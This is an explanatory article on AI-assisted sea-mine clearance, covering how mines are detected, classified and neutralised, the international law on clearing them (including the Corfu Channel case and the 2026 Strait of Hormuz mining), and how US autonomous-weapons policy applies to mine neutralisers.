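# Rules of engagement and human permission in AI-assisted clearance of sea mines

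## How a sea mine is found, classified and destroyed

A sea mine is an explosive charge left in the water to damage or sink a vessel that comes near it. Mine countermeasures (MCM) reduce the danger from mines, whether by hunting them, sweeping them or steering ships around them. This work used to put crews and divers close to the explosive. Navies now do much of it with uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles, which can find an object on the seabed, use software to flag it as resembling a mine, and carry a charge to it.

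A navy may mistakenly detonate a charge beside an object that isn't a mine, or leave a real mine in a channel that everyone believes is clear. States control the work through rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders on when, where and how their militaries may use force. They also require human permission, which means that a person must approve the attack at some point, whether on one object or on everything mine-like in an area. Specialists disagree about when that approval should come, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a navy has learned about an object at each stage of the hunt.

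### Mines and how they fire

The U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare* (1996), an old but detailed public manual, sorts mines by their position in the water. A bottom mine is heavier than water, so it lies on the seabed. It can carry a larger charge than a buoyant mine, but against surface ships it works best in less than 200 feet (about 60 metres) of water. Mud or sand may cover it partly or completely.

A moored mine has a buoyant case, which an anchored cable or chain holds at a set depth. It suits deeper water and threatens submarines as well as ships. If the cable breaks, the case may rise to the surface and drift, still live. A drifting mine has no anchor. Wind and current carry it, so it endangers neutral shipping, and minelayers usually fit it with a device that sinks it after a short time.

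Mines also differ in what sets them off. A contact mine fires when a ship touches it. In one common design, the blow breaks a vial inside a horn on the case, and the liquid runs between the electrodes of a battery, which powers the firing circuit. An influence mine fires without contact, using sensors that respond to the changes a ship makes in its surroundings: a disturbed magnetic field, noise, vibration through the seabed, weak electric currents from the different metals in the hull and propeller, or low pressure under the moving hull. Many influence mines must detect two or three of these signals together before they fire. Some mines are connected by cable to a control station, usually ashore, where people track the target and fire the mine.

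Two settings on influence mines make them harder to clear. A ship counter prevents the mine from firing until a preset number of ships have passed, and an arming delay keeps it inert for several minutes to a year. Several ships may therefore cross an area safely while a working mine remains there.

### Sweeping and hunting

Minesweeping means towing gear through an area to cut mines loose or set them off without first locating each one. A mechanical sweep is a wire, often fitted with cutters, that severs mooring cables; the freed mines float up and someone then has to destroy them. An influence sweep tows equipment that produces a magnetic field, noise or both, so that mines fire at a safe distance behind the towing craft. The gear has to suit the mines' settings, which the sweeping force may not know, and if a mine has a ship counter, the force may have to sweep the same track repeatedly.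 In 1996 the U.S. Navy had no sweep for pressure mines, and its fallback was the "guinea pig", a cargo ship with extra flotation that sailed through the field and absorbed the explosions.

Minehunting means finding mines one at a time with sensors and dealing with each separately. Ship counters and arming delays don't affect it, because a sonar echo does not depend on the fuse, but burial, the material of the case and seabed clutter do. Hunting was also safer for a crewed ship, which could detect a mine before coming within range of the mine's sensors, while a sweeper had to pass over or near the mine first. American forces therefore hunted when conditions allowed and swept when they did not. Uncrewed boats weaken the safety argument for hunting because they can tow sweep gear with nobody aboard. *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)* (2025), a U.S. Navy fact sheet on one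 such boat, dates the initial operational capability of its sweeping system to July 2022.

The two methods also differ in what a person can approve. In minesweeping, a commander can approve the sweep of an area but not each detonation, because nobody knows where the mines are until they explode. Minehunting finds a particular object and records its position before anyone fires anything, so the question of whether a person should confirm the object arises only with this method.

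### One object through the hunt

Suppose a two-metre steel cylinder lies on sand 40 metres beneath a shipping lane. It could be a bottom mine or a length of pipe.

The first step is detection. An underwater vehicle typically surveys the area in parallel lanes (*Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments*, 2018). Its side-looking sonar sends pulses of sound to the left and right and builds an image from the echoes. According to *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition* (Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues, 2026), an object that stands up from the seabed usually appears as a bright highlight with a dark shadow behind it, where no sound reached the bottom. At this stage the navy knows that something sticks up from the sand at roughly this spot. The cylinder is now a contact, meaning anything a sensor has picked out for a closer look.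 Automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data, can pick out contacts, but Powarzyński and colleagues report that trained operators still do most of the interpretation.

Classification means deciding, usually from sonar, whether a contact is mine-like. The operator or the software considers the contact's size, shape and sonar shadow, often after a second look with a higher-resolution sonar or from another side. This was slow with a crewed ship. A patent for untethered mine-identifying vehicles, reproduced by uspto.report, gives a search speed of three to five knots and an average of five to fifteen minutes to classify each contact. The sonar towed by the U.S. Navy's uncrewed boat detects and classifies contacts in a single pass.

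Under the 1996 manual, a contact that the operator cannot confidently call non-mine-like stays mine-like until identification proves otherwise. This rule is sensible if a missed mine is the worse error, but it means that the mine-like category includes, by design, many objects that operators were unsure about.

Someone then has to record the cylinder's position. The U.S. Navy asks for latitude and longitude to a thousandth of a minute, which in latitude is just under two metres. This precision matters most when a different craft does the rest of the job. American crews call it "blow as you go" when the unit that finds an object also destroys it before moving on, and "bumper pool" when that unit carries on searching and another comes back to the object later. McKay, Monga and Raj (2017), in *Robust Sonar ATR Through Bayesian Pose Corrected Sparse Classification*, describe the same division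 between a search-classify-map phase and a reacquire-identify-neutralise phase. Research has mostly aimed at speed in the first phase and accuracy in the second.

Reacquisition is the return to the recorded object at close range. *CONet* (2019) describes the use of magnetic, acoustic or electro-optic sensors for this step. The object found must be the same one the operator studied. If three similar cylinders lie within a few metres of each other, a vehicle can arrive at a convincing object that is the wrong one. A diver or a pilot used to make the match by eye and by sonar. In the newest American arrangement, the vehicle makes it by itself, and the U.S. Navy describes the sequence as "autonomous reacquiring of mine-like objects, followed by operator-directed mine destruction".

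Identification is the judgement that the object is a mine and, if possible, of which type. At this stage, crews normally switch from sound to sight. The U.S. Navy's manual calls for a diver or a remotely operated vehicle, and for an optical system in particular, to make a positive identification. It reasons that crews should not use charges on harmless objects and that commanders should not come to believe in a minefield that does not exist. Both reasons concern wasted effort rather than harm to people or property nearby. The diver, or whoever is watching the camera picture, makes the judgement. Either may see little, because bubbles, marine life and suspended matter scatter light quickly in seawater, and hardly any of a buried mine is visible.

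The order of these steps can vary. The American towed sonar also carries an electro-optic sensor for bottom mines, so an operator who studies its images after the mission may identify the cylinder before the neutraliser (the vehicle that carries the charge) sets out. Destroying the right object then depends on the vehicle reaching that same cylinder.

Neutralisation makes the mine harmless, usually by exploding a charge beside it. Some neutralisers are destroyed in the explosion. The charge may set off the mine's own explosive, which crews call countermining and which leaves no mine-like object behind. Or it may only wreck the firing mechanism or flood the case. The mine is then safe enough for ships to pass, but a case full of explosive stays on the bottom. It may be dangerous to handle, and it may look like a mine on sonar for years.

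The last step is to check whether the attack worked. According to the same manual, a neutralisation charge gives no positive evidence of success on the surface or on sonar, so a diver or a vehicle with a camera has to inspect the cylinder. Commanders may postpone this until after the main objective if time is short, but until it is done the navy does not know whether the lane is clear.

### From the diver's eyes to a still image

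Over the years, people have identified suspected mines from steadily further away. A Navy diver in the 1990s reached the recorded position in an inflatable boat, found the object by eye or with a hand-held sonar, and placed the charge. The U.S. Navy limited these dives to 200 feet, or 300 with different breathing equipment. The work was dangerous, partly because some mines contain devices that fire when anyone tries to raise or open them, but the diver could touch the object and swim around it.

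Tethered vehicles took over much of this. The American AN/SLQ-48 carried lights, a short-range sonar and a television camera, and its pilot steered it from the ship through a cable. A mission took 30 to 45 minutes per contact on average. British and French minehunters had a comparable vehicle, the PAP-104. The pilot saw less than a diver would, but had a continuous view and could move the camera to see the contact from another angle.

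A self-guided neutraliser has no pilot and can work without a cable. It finds its own way back to the object and may send the operator a still image with a request for approval. Each change took a person out of danger but left that person less able to look again before deciding.

### What "mine-like" means

The labels navies give to objects sound more certain than they are. The weakest is "mine-like echo", which means a sonar return that might come from a mine. The U.S. Navy's glossary calls the harmless kind a "nonmine minelike echo", which may not come from a distinct object on the bottom. A mine-like contact (MILC in the American manual, MILCO elsewhere) has been through classification. "Mine-like object" means much the same as "mine-like contact".

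These all describe a sensor image, which depends on far more than the object, so none of them establishes that the object is a mine. According to Powarzyński and colleagues, the pattern of highlight and shadow changes with the frequency of the sonar, its height above the seabed, the angle of the sound, the motion of the vehicle, the roughness of the bottom and the degree of burial, among other things. The same target can look quite different on two passes, and under some conditions rocks or debris resemble mines. Minelayers can exploit this by scattering dummies, which can be any objects with a mine-like sonar image, and by giving real mines irregular shapes or sound-absorbing coatings so that they do not look like mines. The National Academies' *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) points out that a handful of real mines makes a highly effective minefield on a rough seabed with many harmless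 objects that resemble mines.

A bottom object that is not a mine is called a NOMBO almost everywhere, but sources expand the abbreviation differently. The National Academies use "Non-Mine, Mine-Like Bottom Object", meaning something that resembles a mine but is not one. *Side-scan sonar imaging data of underwater vehicles for mine detection* (Pessanha Santos, Moura and colleagues, 2024), which uses data from Portuguese Navy divers, has "non-mine-like bottom object", meaning something that does not resemble a mine. The American phrase implies that somebody has ruled out a mine despite the object's appearance, while the Portuguese one describes only how the object looked on sonar. The U.S. manual's glossary follows the American meaning, but its account of classification uses NOMBO as the opposite of a mine-like contact.

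"Possible mine" and "probable mine" mark rising confidence that an object is a mine. These labels need the most care because their wording and thresholds vary between navies. An operator who reads "probable" in an ally's report cannot tell from the word alone whether a camera has been near the object. The reference numbers in the 1996 American manual avoid this problem because they do not record degrees of confidence. Each begins with C for a mine-like contact, M for a known mine, N for a non-mine, or R for a mine-like contact later reclassified as a non-mine. The cylinder under the shipping lane would carry a C until identification changed the letter to M or R, however strongly the sonar operator suspected a mine.

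Civilian clearance teams are even more cautious in how they label objects. The list of abbreviations in the underwater clearance guide from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, GICHD (2016), includes "contact of interest", a term that does not specify what the object is.

The distinction also applies to software. Pessanha Santos and colleagues published 1,170 sonar images in which they marked 432 mine-like contacts and 235 NOMBOs, with no label for confirmed mines. A program trained on those images can learn to pick out what the annotators considered mine-like, but not which of those objects were mines.

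### Three questions, and where a person answers them

Much confusion about permission comes from running three questions together.

Whether a force may clear mines in a given area depends on law and on orders, above all the rules of engagement, which the U.S. Navy defines as directives that authorise the use of force and set its circumstances and limits. A commander can settle this before any vehicle enters the water, because it does not depend on what the vehicle finds.

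A force must determine from evidence whether an object is a mine. Even full authority to clear a strait does not settle this, because an object found there may be a pipe.

Even when an object is certainly a mine and lies in waters the force is allowed to clear, firing the charge immediately is not always justified. A diver may be in the water nearby. The mine may lie beside a pipeline, a wellhead or a dock, in which case the 1996 manual suggests moving it before destroying it. The commander may also want it intact, because recovering a few mines to learn their settings can be among the highest priorities early in an operation.

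A permission gate is a point at which the system must stop until an authorised person approves the next step. Designers can put one before launch, before the vehicle closes on the object, before firing, or at all of these points. A system with a human in the loop cannot engage a target until a person approves that engagement. A system with a human on the loop may engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so it can still fire the charge if the communications link fails or the operator is busy.

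Neither term specifies what the person must know. An operator who approves a shot because the screen reads "mine-like" is just as much in the loop as one who has studied a clear photograph of the mine, even though the first operator has not established that the object is a mine.

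## Who may order mines to be cleared, and in whose waters

A state's authority to clear mines comes from international law, whose rules vary by area of water. The state then authorises the operator through its own orders.

### Who must remove a mine, and who may

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is the only binding treaty on sea mines. States adopted it after the Russo-Japanese War, with contact mines in mind. Under Article 5, when a war ends, the states that fought it must do their utmost to remove the mines they laid. Each must clear its own waters with the least possible delay, and a state that moored mines off its enemy's coast must tell the enemy where they are. The convention also bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the minelayer loses control of them.

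These duties are loosely defined. *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance*, a 2026 article, points out that many wars now stop at a ceasefire and never formally end, so it is unclear when the duty to clear mines begins. Nobody has defined how many ships, or how much money or time, a state must commit to do its "utmost". A state that has lost track of its mines still has to remove them, though it may no longer be able to.

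Others may help clear mines, even though the minelayer has a duty to remove them. The San Remo Manual and the newer Newport Manual, both written by groups of legal experts, restate the law of naval warfare but are not binding. Under paragraph 91 of the San Remo Manual, the parties to a war should try to agree, with each other and where appropriate with other states, on sharing information, giving technical help and clearing mines jointly. The San Remo Manual also lets a neutral state clear mines that a belligerent laid unlawfully. It does not specify who decides whether the mines were unlawful, and a neutral state that decides for itself may appear to have joined the war.

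No state has sovereignty over the high seas, so a navy needs no coastal state's consent to clear mines there. A coastal state does have sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. In peacetime, a foreign navy needs that state's consent to clear mines in those waters, unless the UN Security Council has authorised the operation.

Once states are at war, each may attack the other's weapons, including mines, in the other's waters. Whether a state may lawfully fight the war at all is a separate question under the UN Charter. Under the San Remo Manual, a belligerent may use force in a neutral neighbour's waters only if its enemy is misusing those waters, the neutral state has had notice and reasonable time to stop the misuse, and the threat is serious and immediate.

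Straits are harder because many lie entirely inside territorial seas. According to Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026), wider territorial seas brought about 138 more straits under the jurisdiction of coastal states. In exchange, those states had to accept "transit passage", a stronger right than the "innocent passage" that foreign ships have in ordinary territorial waters. The *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the legal manual of the American sea services, applies transit passage to the Strait of Hormuz.

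Rights of passage are rights to travel through another state's waters. A ship in transit can reasonably use sonar to avoid mines in its path, but a vehicle that surveys parallel lanes and stops to blow up mines is not in transit. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) also requires ships in transit passage to get permission from the bordering states before surveying.

### The Corfu Channel case

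The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case* (1949), which concerned the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British Navy had swept a channel there in October 1944 and checked it twice in early 1945, finding no mines. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers, and Albania then insisted that foreign ships get permission before entering its waters. Britain rejected this and, on 22 October, sent two cruisers and two destroyers through the strait, partly to test how Albania would react.

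The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda. A second destroyer, *Volage*, took *Saumarez* in tow and struck another mine. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured.

Britain then announced that it would sweep the channel, and Albania refused to allow this inside its territorial waters. The international board responsible for clearing mines after the Second World War agreed that the channel needed another sweep, but only with Albania's consent. On 10 November Britain gave two days' notice of the sweep, and Albania protested. It did not object to a sweep of the shipping channel itself, but wanted a joint commission to decide first where the channel ran.

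Britain went ahead on 12 and 13 November, in what both governments later called Operation Retail. Minesweepers worked in Albanian waters while an aircraft carrier, cruisers and other warships stood by and a French officer observed. The sweepers cut 22 moored contact mines of a German type where the destroyers had struck mines. Each held about 600 pounds (270 kilograms) of explosive.

The Court never established who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible for the explosions, by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known of the minefield and had warned nobody. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the minelayers would have passed within about 500 metres of a closely watched coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the Court's experts tested whether lookouts could have detected such an operation. Observers at a monastery on the shore saw a blacked-out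 27-metre vessel at 570 metres and heard its engine at 1,800 metres.

Albanian lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them. The Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. It did not rely on Hague Convention VIII, which applies in wartime.

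The judges also found, by fourteen votes to two, that the British passage in October had been lawful. In peacetime, warships may pass innocently, without asking permission, through a strait that joins two parts of the high seas and is used for international navigation.

But the Court ruled unanimously against Britain on the sweep. Britain had already conceded that Albania had clearly refused permission, that minesweeping was not innocent passage, and that in principle a state may not assemble a large number of warships in another's waters to sweep mines. It pleaded extreme urgency and offered several justifications.

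One was permission from Greece, to which a regional board had assigned that sector for routine sweeping. The Court found the assignment nominal. When the board made it, everyone thought the channel was already clear, and nobody had consulted Albania.

Britain mainly argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. The International Court of Justice called this supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and observed that only the most powerful states could use it. Britain also described the sweep as self-protection or self-help. The judges rejected that too, reasoning that respect for territorial sovereignty is an essential foundation of relations between states. Albania's inaction after the explosions and its slow replies were extenuating circumstances, but they did not make the sweep lawful.

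Britain had no authority to remove the 22 objects, even though all of them were mines, ships used the channel, and other mines from the same field had just killed dozens of people. Correct identification of a mine, whether by a navy's software or its operators, cannot replace the coastal state's consent.

However, the Court did not order Britain to pay for the sweep, and treated its declaration as sufficient satisfaction for Albania. It also relied on the minefield that the sweep had uncovered when it held Albania responsible. The ruling concerned a peacetime sweep that Britain defended mainly as a way to gather evidence. A navy that cleared mines because ships were about to sail into them, while the coastal state did nothing, would have a better argument than Britain had, though I would not assume that it would win.

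### Is destroying a mine a use of force against its owner?

The Court found a breach of Albania's sovereignty. It did not decide whether cutting the mines was a use of force. It never identified the mines' owner, so it could not have found that the owner had been wronged. The case therefore settles little about what one state owes another whose mine it destroys.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. A mine belongs to a state's armed forces, and a navy that explodes a charge beside it destroys military property by military means. If blowing up an empty patrol boat at its mooring is a use of force, it is hard to see why blowing up a moored mine is not. But a mine in a shipping lane is often a hazard that its owner had a duty to disclose or remove.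 It has no crew, and destroying it may only produce the result the law already required.

The location of the mines probably decides most cases. Destroying a stray mine on the high seas looks like removing a hazard, but sending a fleet into a state's own waters to destroy the minefield that protects its harbour looks like an attack on that state. Location matters much less between two states that are openly at war, but it matters again once a ceasefire begins.

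A state that has suffered an armed attack may use force in self-defence that would otherwise be unlawful, provided the force is necessary and proportionate. In the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States (2003), the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough to trigger this right. But it found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine suggestive but not conclusive, and it rejected the American justification for destroying Iranian oil platforms in response. Destroying mines is easier to justify as necessary and proportionate than striking the minelayer's other property, but the state must still show who attacked it.

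A ship's commander has a narrower right of self-defence, which American standing rules allow the commander to use without a new order. A crew that sees a mine drifting towards the hull can shoot at it. This reasoning does not apply to a planned hunt. When a bottom mine lies several miles from the nearest ship, there is time to ask for permission, and if the boat beside it is uncrewed, nobody aboard needs protecting.

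### How the law becomes an order

Rules of engagement turn these legal limits into orders, and they are often stricter than the law because governments have political and diplomatic reasons for restraint. According to the U.S. Navy's 1996 manual, American rules come from the president and the secretary of defense, through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to the theatre commander, who issues them. They should cover both laying mines and countering an enemy's mines.

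Standing rules apply at all times, and supplementary measures grant or withhold permissions for one mission. In a mine hunt, one measure might let vehicles survey as far as a given line on the chart. Another might permit neutralisation within a shipping lane but leave any decision to use a charge near a pipeline to the force commander.

American doctrine treats laying mines as a graver decision than clearing them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (JP 3-15, 2016) says that authority to lay mines originates with the president, because mining international waters or foreign territory is generally a hostile act. Forces laying mines in an ally's waters also need that ally's permission. The executive summary sets no comparable presidential requirement for clearance. It describes a mine warfare commander, who advises the naval commander on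 both laying and clearing, and a subordinate mine countermeasures commander for an assigned area. A large operation may have several mine countermeasures commanders. This arrangement suits clearance on the high seas or in a country's own ports, but after the Corfu Channel case a government has good reason to decide for itself whether its navy enters another country's waters.

The government and its commanders then divide the remaining decisions through delegation. For the steel cylinder in the shipping lane, the government might authorise clearance of the lane, and the force commander might set the boundaries and dates of the operation. The MCM commander might choose which contacts to attack and decide whether the operator may fire without asking for further permission. Any of them could keep the final approval for themselves.

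Section 1.9 of the 1996 manual mostly covers problems that arise when forces with different rules work together. Surveying a minefield may take a force into or near an adversary's territorial waters, so the ROE must specify what both the MCM force and its escorts may do there. A relaxation of the escorts' rules may not apply to the minehunters beside them, and the manual warns of "considerable confusion" if neither knows of the difference. An American unit under a NATO commander's control follows NATO's rules, but one that only supports a NATO force stays under American rules. NATO publishes its general maritime doctrine as AJP-3.1, while the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves the ROE for each operation.

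Governments in a coalition can set national caveats, which are limits on how their own forces are used. A country might lend a minehunter on condition that it only locates mines, or that it stays out of one coastal state's waters. The coalition's commander then has to assign areas and tasks by nationality as well as by equipment. Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) names Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and an EU naval operation among the possible contributors there, and each could set its own conditions.

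The rules of engagement in force are mostly classified. Public documents, now ten and thirty years old, explain how commanders issue and delegate these rules, but the permissions themselves are seldom published. Public sources therefore rarely show who held the authority to fire in a particular clearance.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and the territorial seas of Iran and Oman cover all of it. Both lanes of the traffic separation scheme, the marked routes for ships entering and leaving the Gulf, lie in Omani waters, according to LMITAC's *EU proposes a naval mission*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran reportedly mined the strait. American officials described small boats laying mines in the dark without recording where, as Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* reports, and some of the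 mines drifted. A mine may therefore belong to Iran, lie in Omani waters and endanger ships from any country.

Iran has accepted that clearing the mines is its job. The memorandum it agreed with the United States in June refers to "de-mining by the Islamic Republic of Iran" and sets 30 days for restoring traffic, according to Axios' *READ* (2026), which transcribed an American official's reading of the text to reporters. The two countries also promised to respect each other's sovereignty and to start no military operation against each other. Until fighting resumed on 7 July, those promises would have made an American sweep of Iranian waters without Iran's agreement hard to defend.

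Iran also claims control over who passes through the strait. In November its chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that the strait has no "free waters" and that the laws of the two coastal states govern it (International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest*). The memorandum required future arrangements to follow applicable international law, but this left the issue unresolved because Iran and most other states disagree on that law (Lawfare).

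Oman is a party to UNCLOS, but Iran and the United States are not. Just Security's *Iran’s Conditions for Reopening Hormuz* (2026) argues that transit passage still binds all three as customary law. It also argues that even if Iran were exempt from that rule, an older rule would forbid Iran from closing the strait or requiring ships to get its permission to pass.

Oman supports free passage but has been careful about mine clearance. On 1 July its foreign minister said that Iran was responsible for clearance and should ask others for help if it could not do the work, as The Maritime Executive's *Oman Makes Most Unequivocal Statement Yet on Hormuz Transits* (2026) reported. In that statement he neither invited the U.S. Navy to clear Omani waters nor objected to its doing so. Oman has tried to stay neutral, and it was still discussing the safety of shipping corridors with Iran on 17 November,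 according to Al-Monitor's *Oman, Iran discuss safeguarding maritime corridors, as attacks in Hormuz increase* (2026).

American forces cleared mines regardless. In August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, announced that they had cleared the "internationally recognized" shipping lanes, as Schuler reported in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (2026). According to gCaptain, President Trump said that the navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's "International Waters". Internationally recognized lanes can still lie in Omani territory, and at its narrowest point the strait lies entirely within the territorial seas of Iran and Oman.

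Central Command says the clearance is meant to protect freedom of navigation (Gulf News' *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz*). This explains why the United States wanted the mines gone, but it is a weak legal basis for removing them. Britain's right of passage through the Corfu Channel did not give it the right to sweep the channel for mines.

The Security Council could have supplied the authority. Bahrain's first draft resolution would have let states use "all necessary means" to secure the strait, according to Security Council Report (2026). Russia, China and France opposed any approval of force. The sponsors cut the text back to defensive means and then removed the authorisation altogether, as PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution* describes. The remaining text encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorts. It won eleven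 votes in April, but China and Russia vetoed it (UN News, 2026). The United States and Gulf states drafted another text in May. *US and Gulf states draft UN Security Council resolution* (Ruthven, 2026) reported that it would require Iran to disclose the number and location of its mines and cooperate in their removal.

Collective self-defence is a stronger basis. Just Security's August analysis considers the original American attack on Iran unlawful, but finds that Iran's strikes on neighbouring states entitled those states to ask for American help. Clearing mines that threaten their shipping fits the purpose of defending them much better than blockading Iranian ports does. The right depends on a request, covers only necessary and proportionate measures, and ends once the Iranian operations are fully over. It justifies force against Iran but does not justify entering the waters of a neutral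 Oman.

Oman's consent would therefore be the soundest basis for clearing the main lanes, and the two governments could have agreed it privately. Central Command linked the passage of two American destroyers on 11 April to mine clearance, but *Mined and Blockaded* left open whether it was clearance, an exercise of navigation rights or part of the blockade. Just Security expected the American characterisation to affect whether allied navies could join.

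The authority to clear mines also has to remain in force, because minelaying may not be over. Central Command reported that on 29 November it destroyed an Iranian uncrewed boat that was trying to lay mines, and that the primary routes remained clear, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard reported new mine strikes on tankers, which no shipping authority had confirmed. If a mine breaks loose in an Omani lane and drifts north into Iranian waters, Oman's consent no longer covers its destruction, and an MCM commander whose orders cover only the lane has to request new authority.

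## Whether rules on autonomous weapons cover mine neutralisers

An order to clear a shipping lane doesn't settle how much of the work a vehicle may do by itself. Some governments have separate policies on autonomy in weapons. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is unusually detailed. Its examples are aircraft, tanks, ships and homing munitions. It mentions mines only in a list of things it does not cover, and it does not mention mine clearance.

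The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the 2023 edition as the latest in March 2026. In June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unconfirmed, so anyone classifying a real system would need to check for a newer text.

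### What the directive requires

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, the system is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and home in, provided the operator decides which ones to attack.

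A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class or type of target. An operator who approves a list of twelve numbered contacts has probably selected a specific group, but one who approves "every mine-like object in the lane" has not.

The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Here, "identification" means only picking something out, so an operator who chooses a blurred sonar contact for attack has selected a target, even without confirming that it is a mine.

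Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated text that the Pentagon kept this phrase unchanged in 2023. The phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The requirement does not mean that someone must approve each shot. A commander who sets an area and conditions beforehand also exercises judgement, but whether that is enough is disputed.

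The rules also require a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. The controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, the risk to non-targets, the plans for realistic testing and the weapon's legality. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need,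 and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The directive determines which weapons get extra scrutiny and, as Lawfare points out, doesn't ban any particular type. Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding that scrutiny is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

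### Does the exemption for mines extend to mine clearance?

The directive does not apply to "mines" or "unexploded explosive ordnance". This exemption might cover only the objects themselves, so that a mine that sinks ships with no operator involved needs no senior review. Or it might also cover equipment for dealing with them, including a vehicle that blows them up.

The narrower reading fits the text better. Most items on the list are kinds of equipment: unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) listed mines in the same sentence, right after manually guided munitions. Mines also need an exemption because many would otherwise meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. An anti-tank mine with sensors selects and engages its own targets, if crudely (Sauer 2024, *An Ethical Mine Field?*), and so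 does an influence mine at sea.

The exemption for unexploded ordnance is hard to interpret. Nobody designs or buys a bomb that has failed to go off, so there was little reason to exempt it as a weapon, which suggests that the drafters may have been thinking of disposal work. But they did not exempt disposal equipment by name, which they could easily have done. Unless the Pentagon has ruled otherwise, it is safer to assume that a neutraliser is not exempt merely because its target is a mine. Oddly, this means the policy may cover the vehicle that hunts a mine even though it exempts the mine, which attacks ships by itself.

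A navy might instead argue that a neutraliser is not a weapon. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" and leaves the definition of a weapon system to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. That dictionary has long described a weapon system as one or more weapons with the equipment, people and means of delivery needed to use them, which doesn't settle whether a demolition charge is a weapon or a tool. The charge destroys an enemy's military equipment with explosives, and the directive covers force against materiel as well as people, so "weapon" seems the better description. If the charge were only a tool, the directive would not cover even a neutraliser that chose its own targets, although it could attack the wrong object just as a missile can.

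### Four ways to clear a mine

If a pilot steers a neutraliser through a cable while watching its camera, and the explosion destroys the vehicle, it is a munition that an operator guides manually. The directive excludes such munitions and gives wire guidance as an example. A reusable vehicle such as the PAP-104, which leaves a charge and returns, is harder to call a munition. It is a remotely operated armed platform, and the directive covers any autonomous or semi-autonomous functions on it. If the pilot steers and fires it, it may have no such functions to regulate. A cable alone does not make a vehicle manually guided, because some vehicles could use it only to send pictures while software steers.

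A neutraliser that homes in on an object a person selected is semi-autonomous. It needs no senior review unless it also has a mode meant to let it choose targets itself. The newest American arrangement, in which the vehicle reacquires the object and an operator directs its destruction, appears to fall into this category.

The difficulty is in reacquiring the selected object. The directive treats "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. That is hard when three similar cylinders lie a few metres apart. A vehicle that goes to the wrong cylinder attacks something nobody selected, which the directive calls an unintended engagement. The vehicle remains a semi-autonomous system, because the definition depends on what the system is intended to engage.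 The directive is less clear about whether an attack is unintended when an operator mistakes a pipe for a mine, since the vehicle destroys the object the operator chose.

The directive counts a neutraliser as autonomous if it can search an area, classify what it finds and attack without human permission, even if the navy plans to keep that capability switched off. Such a weapon would need senior review unless an exception applied.

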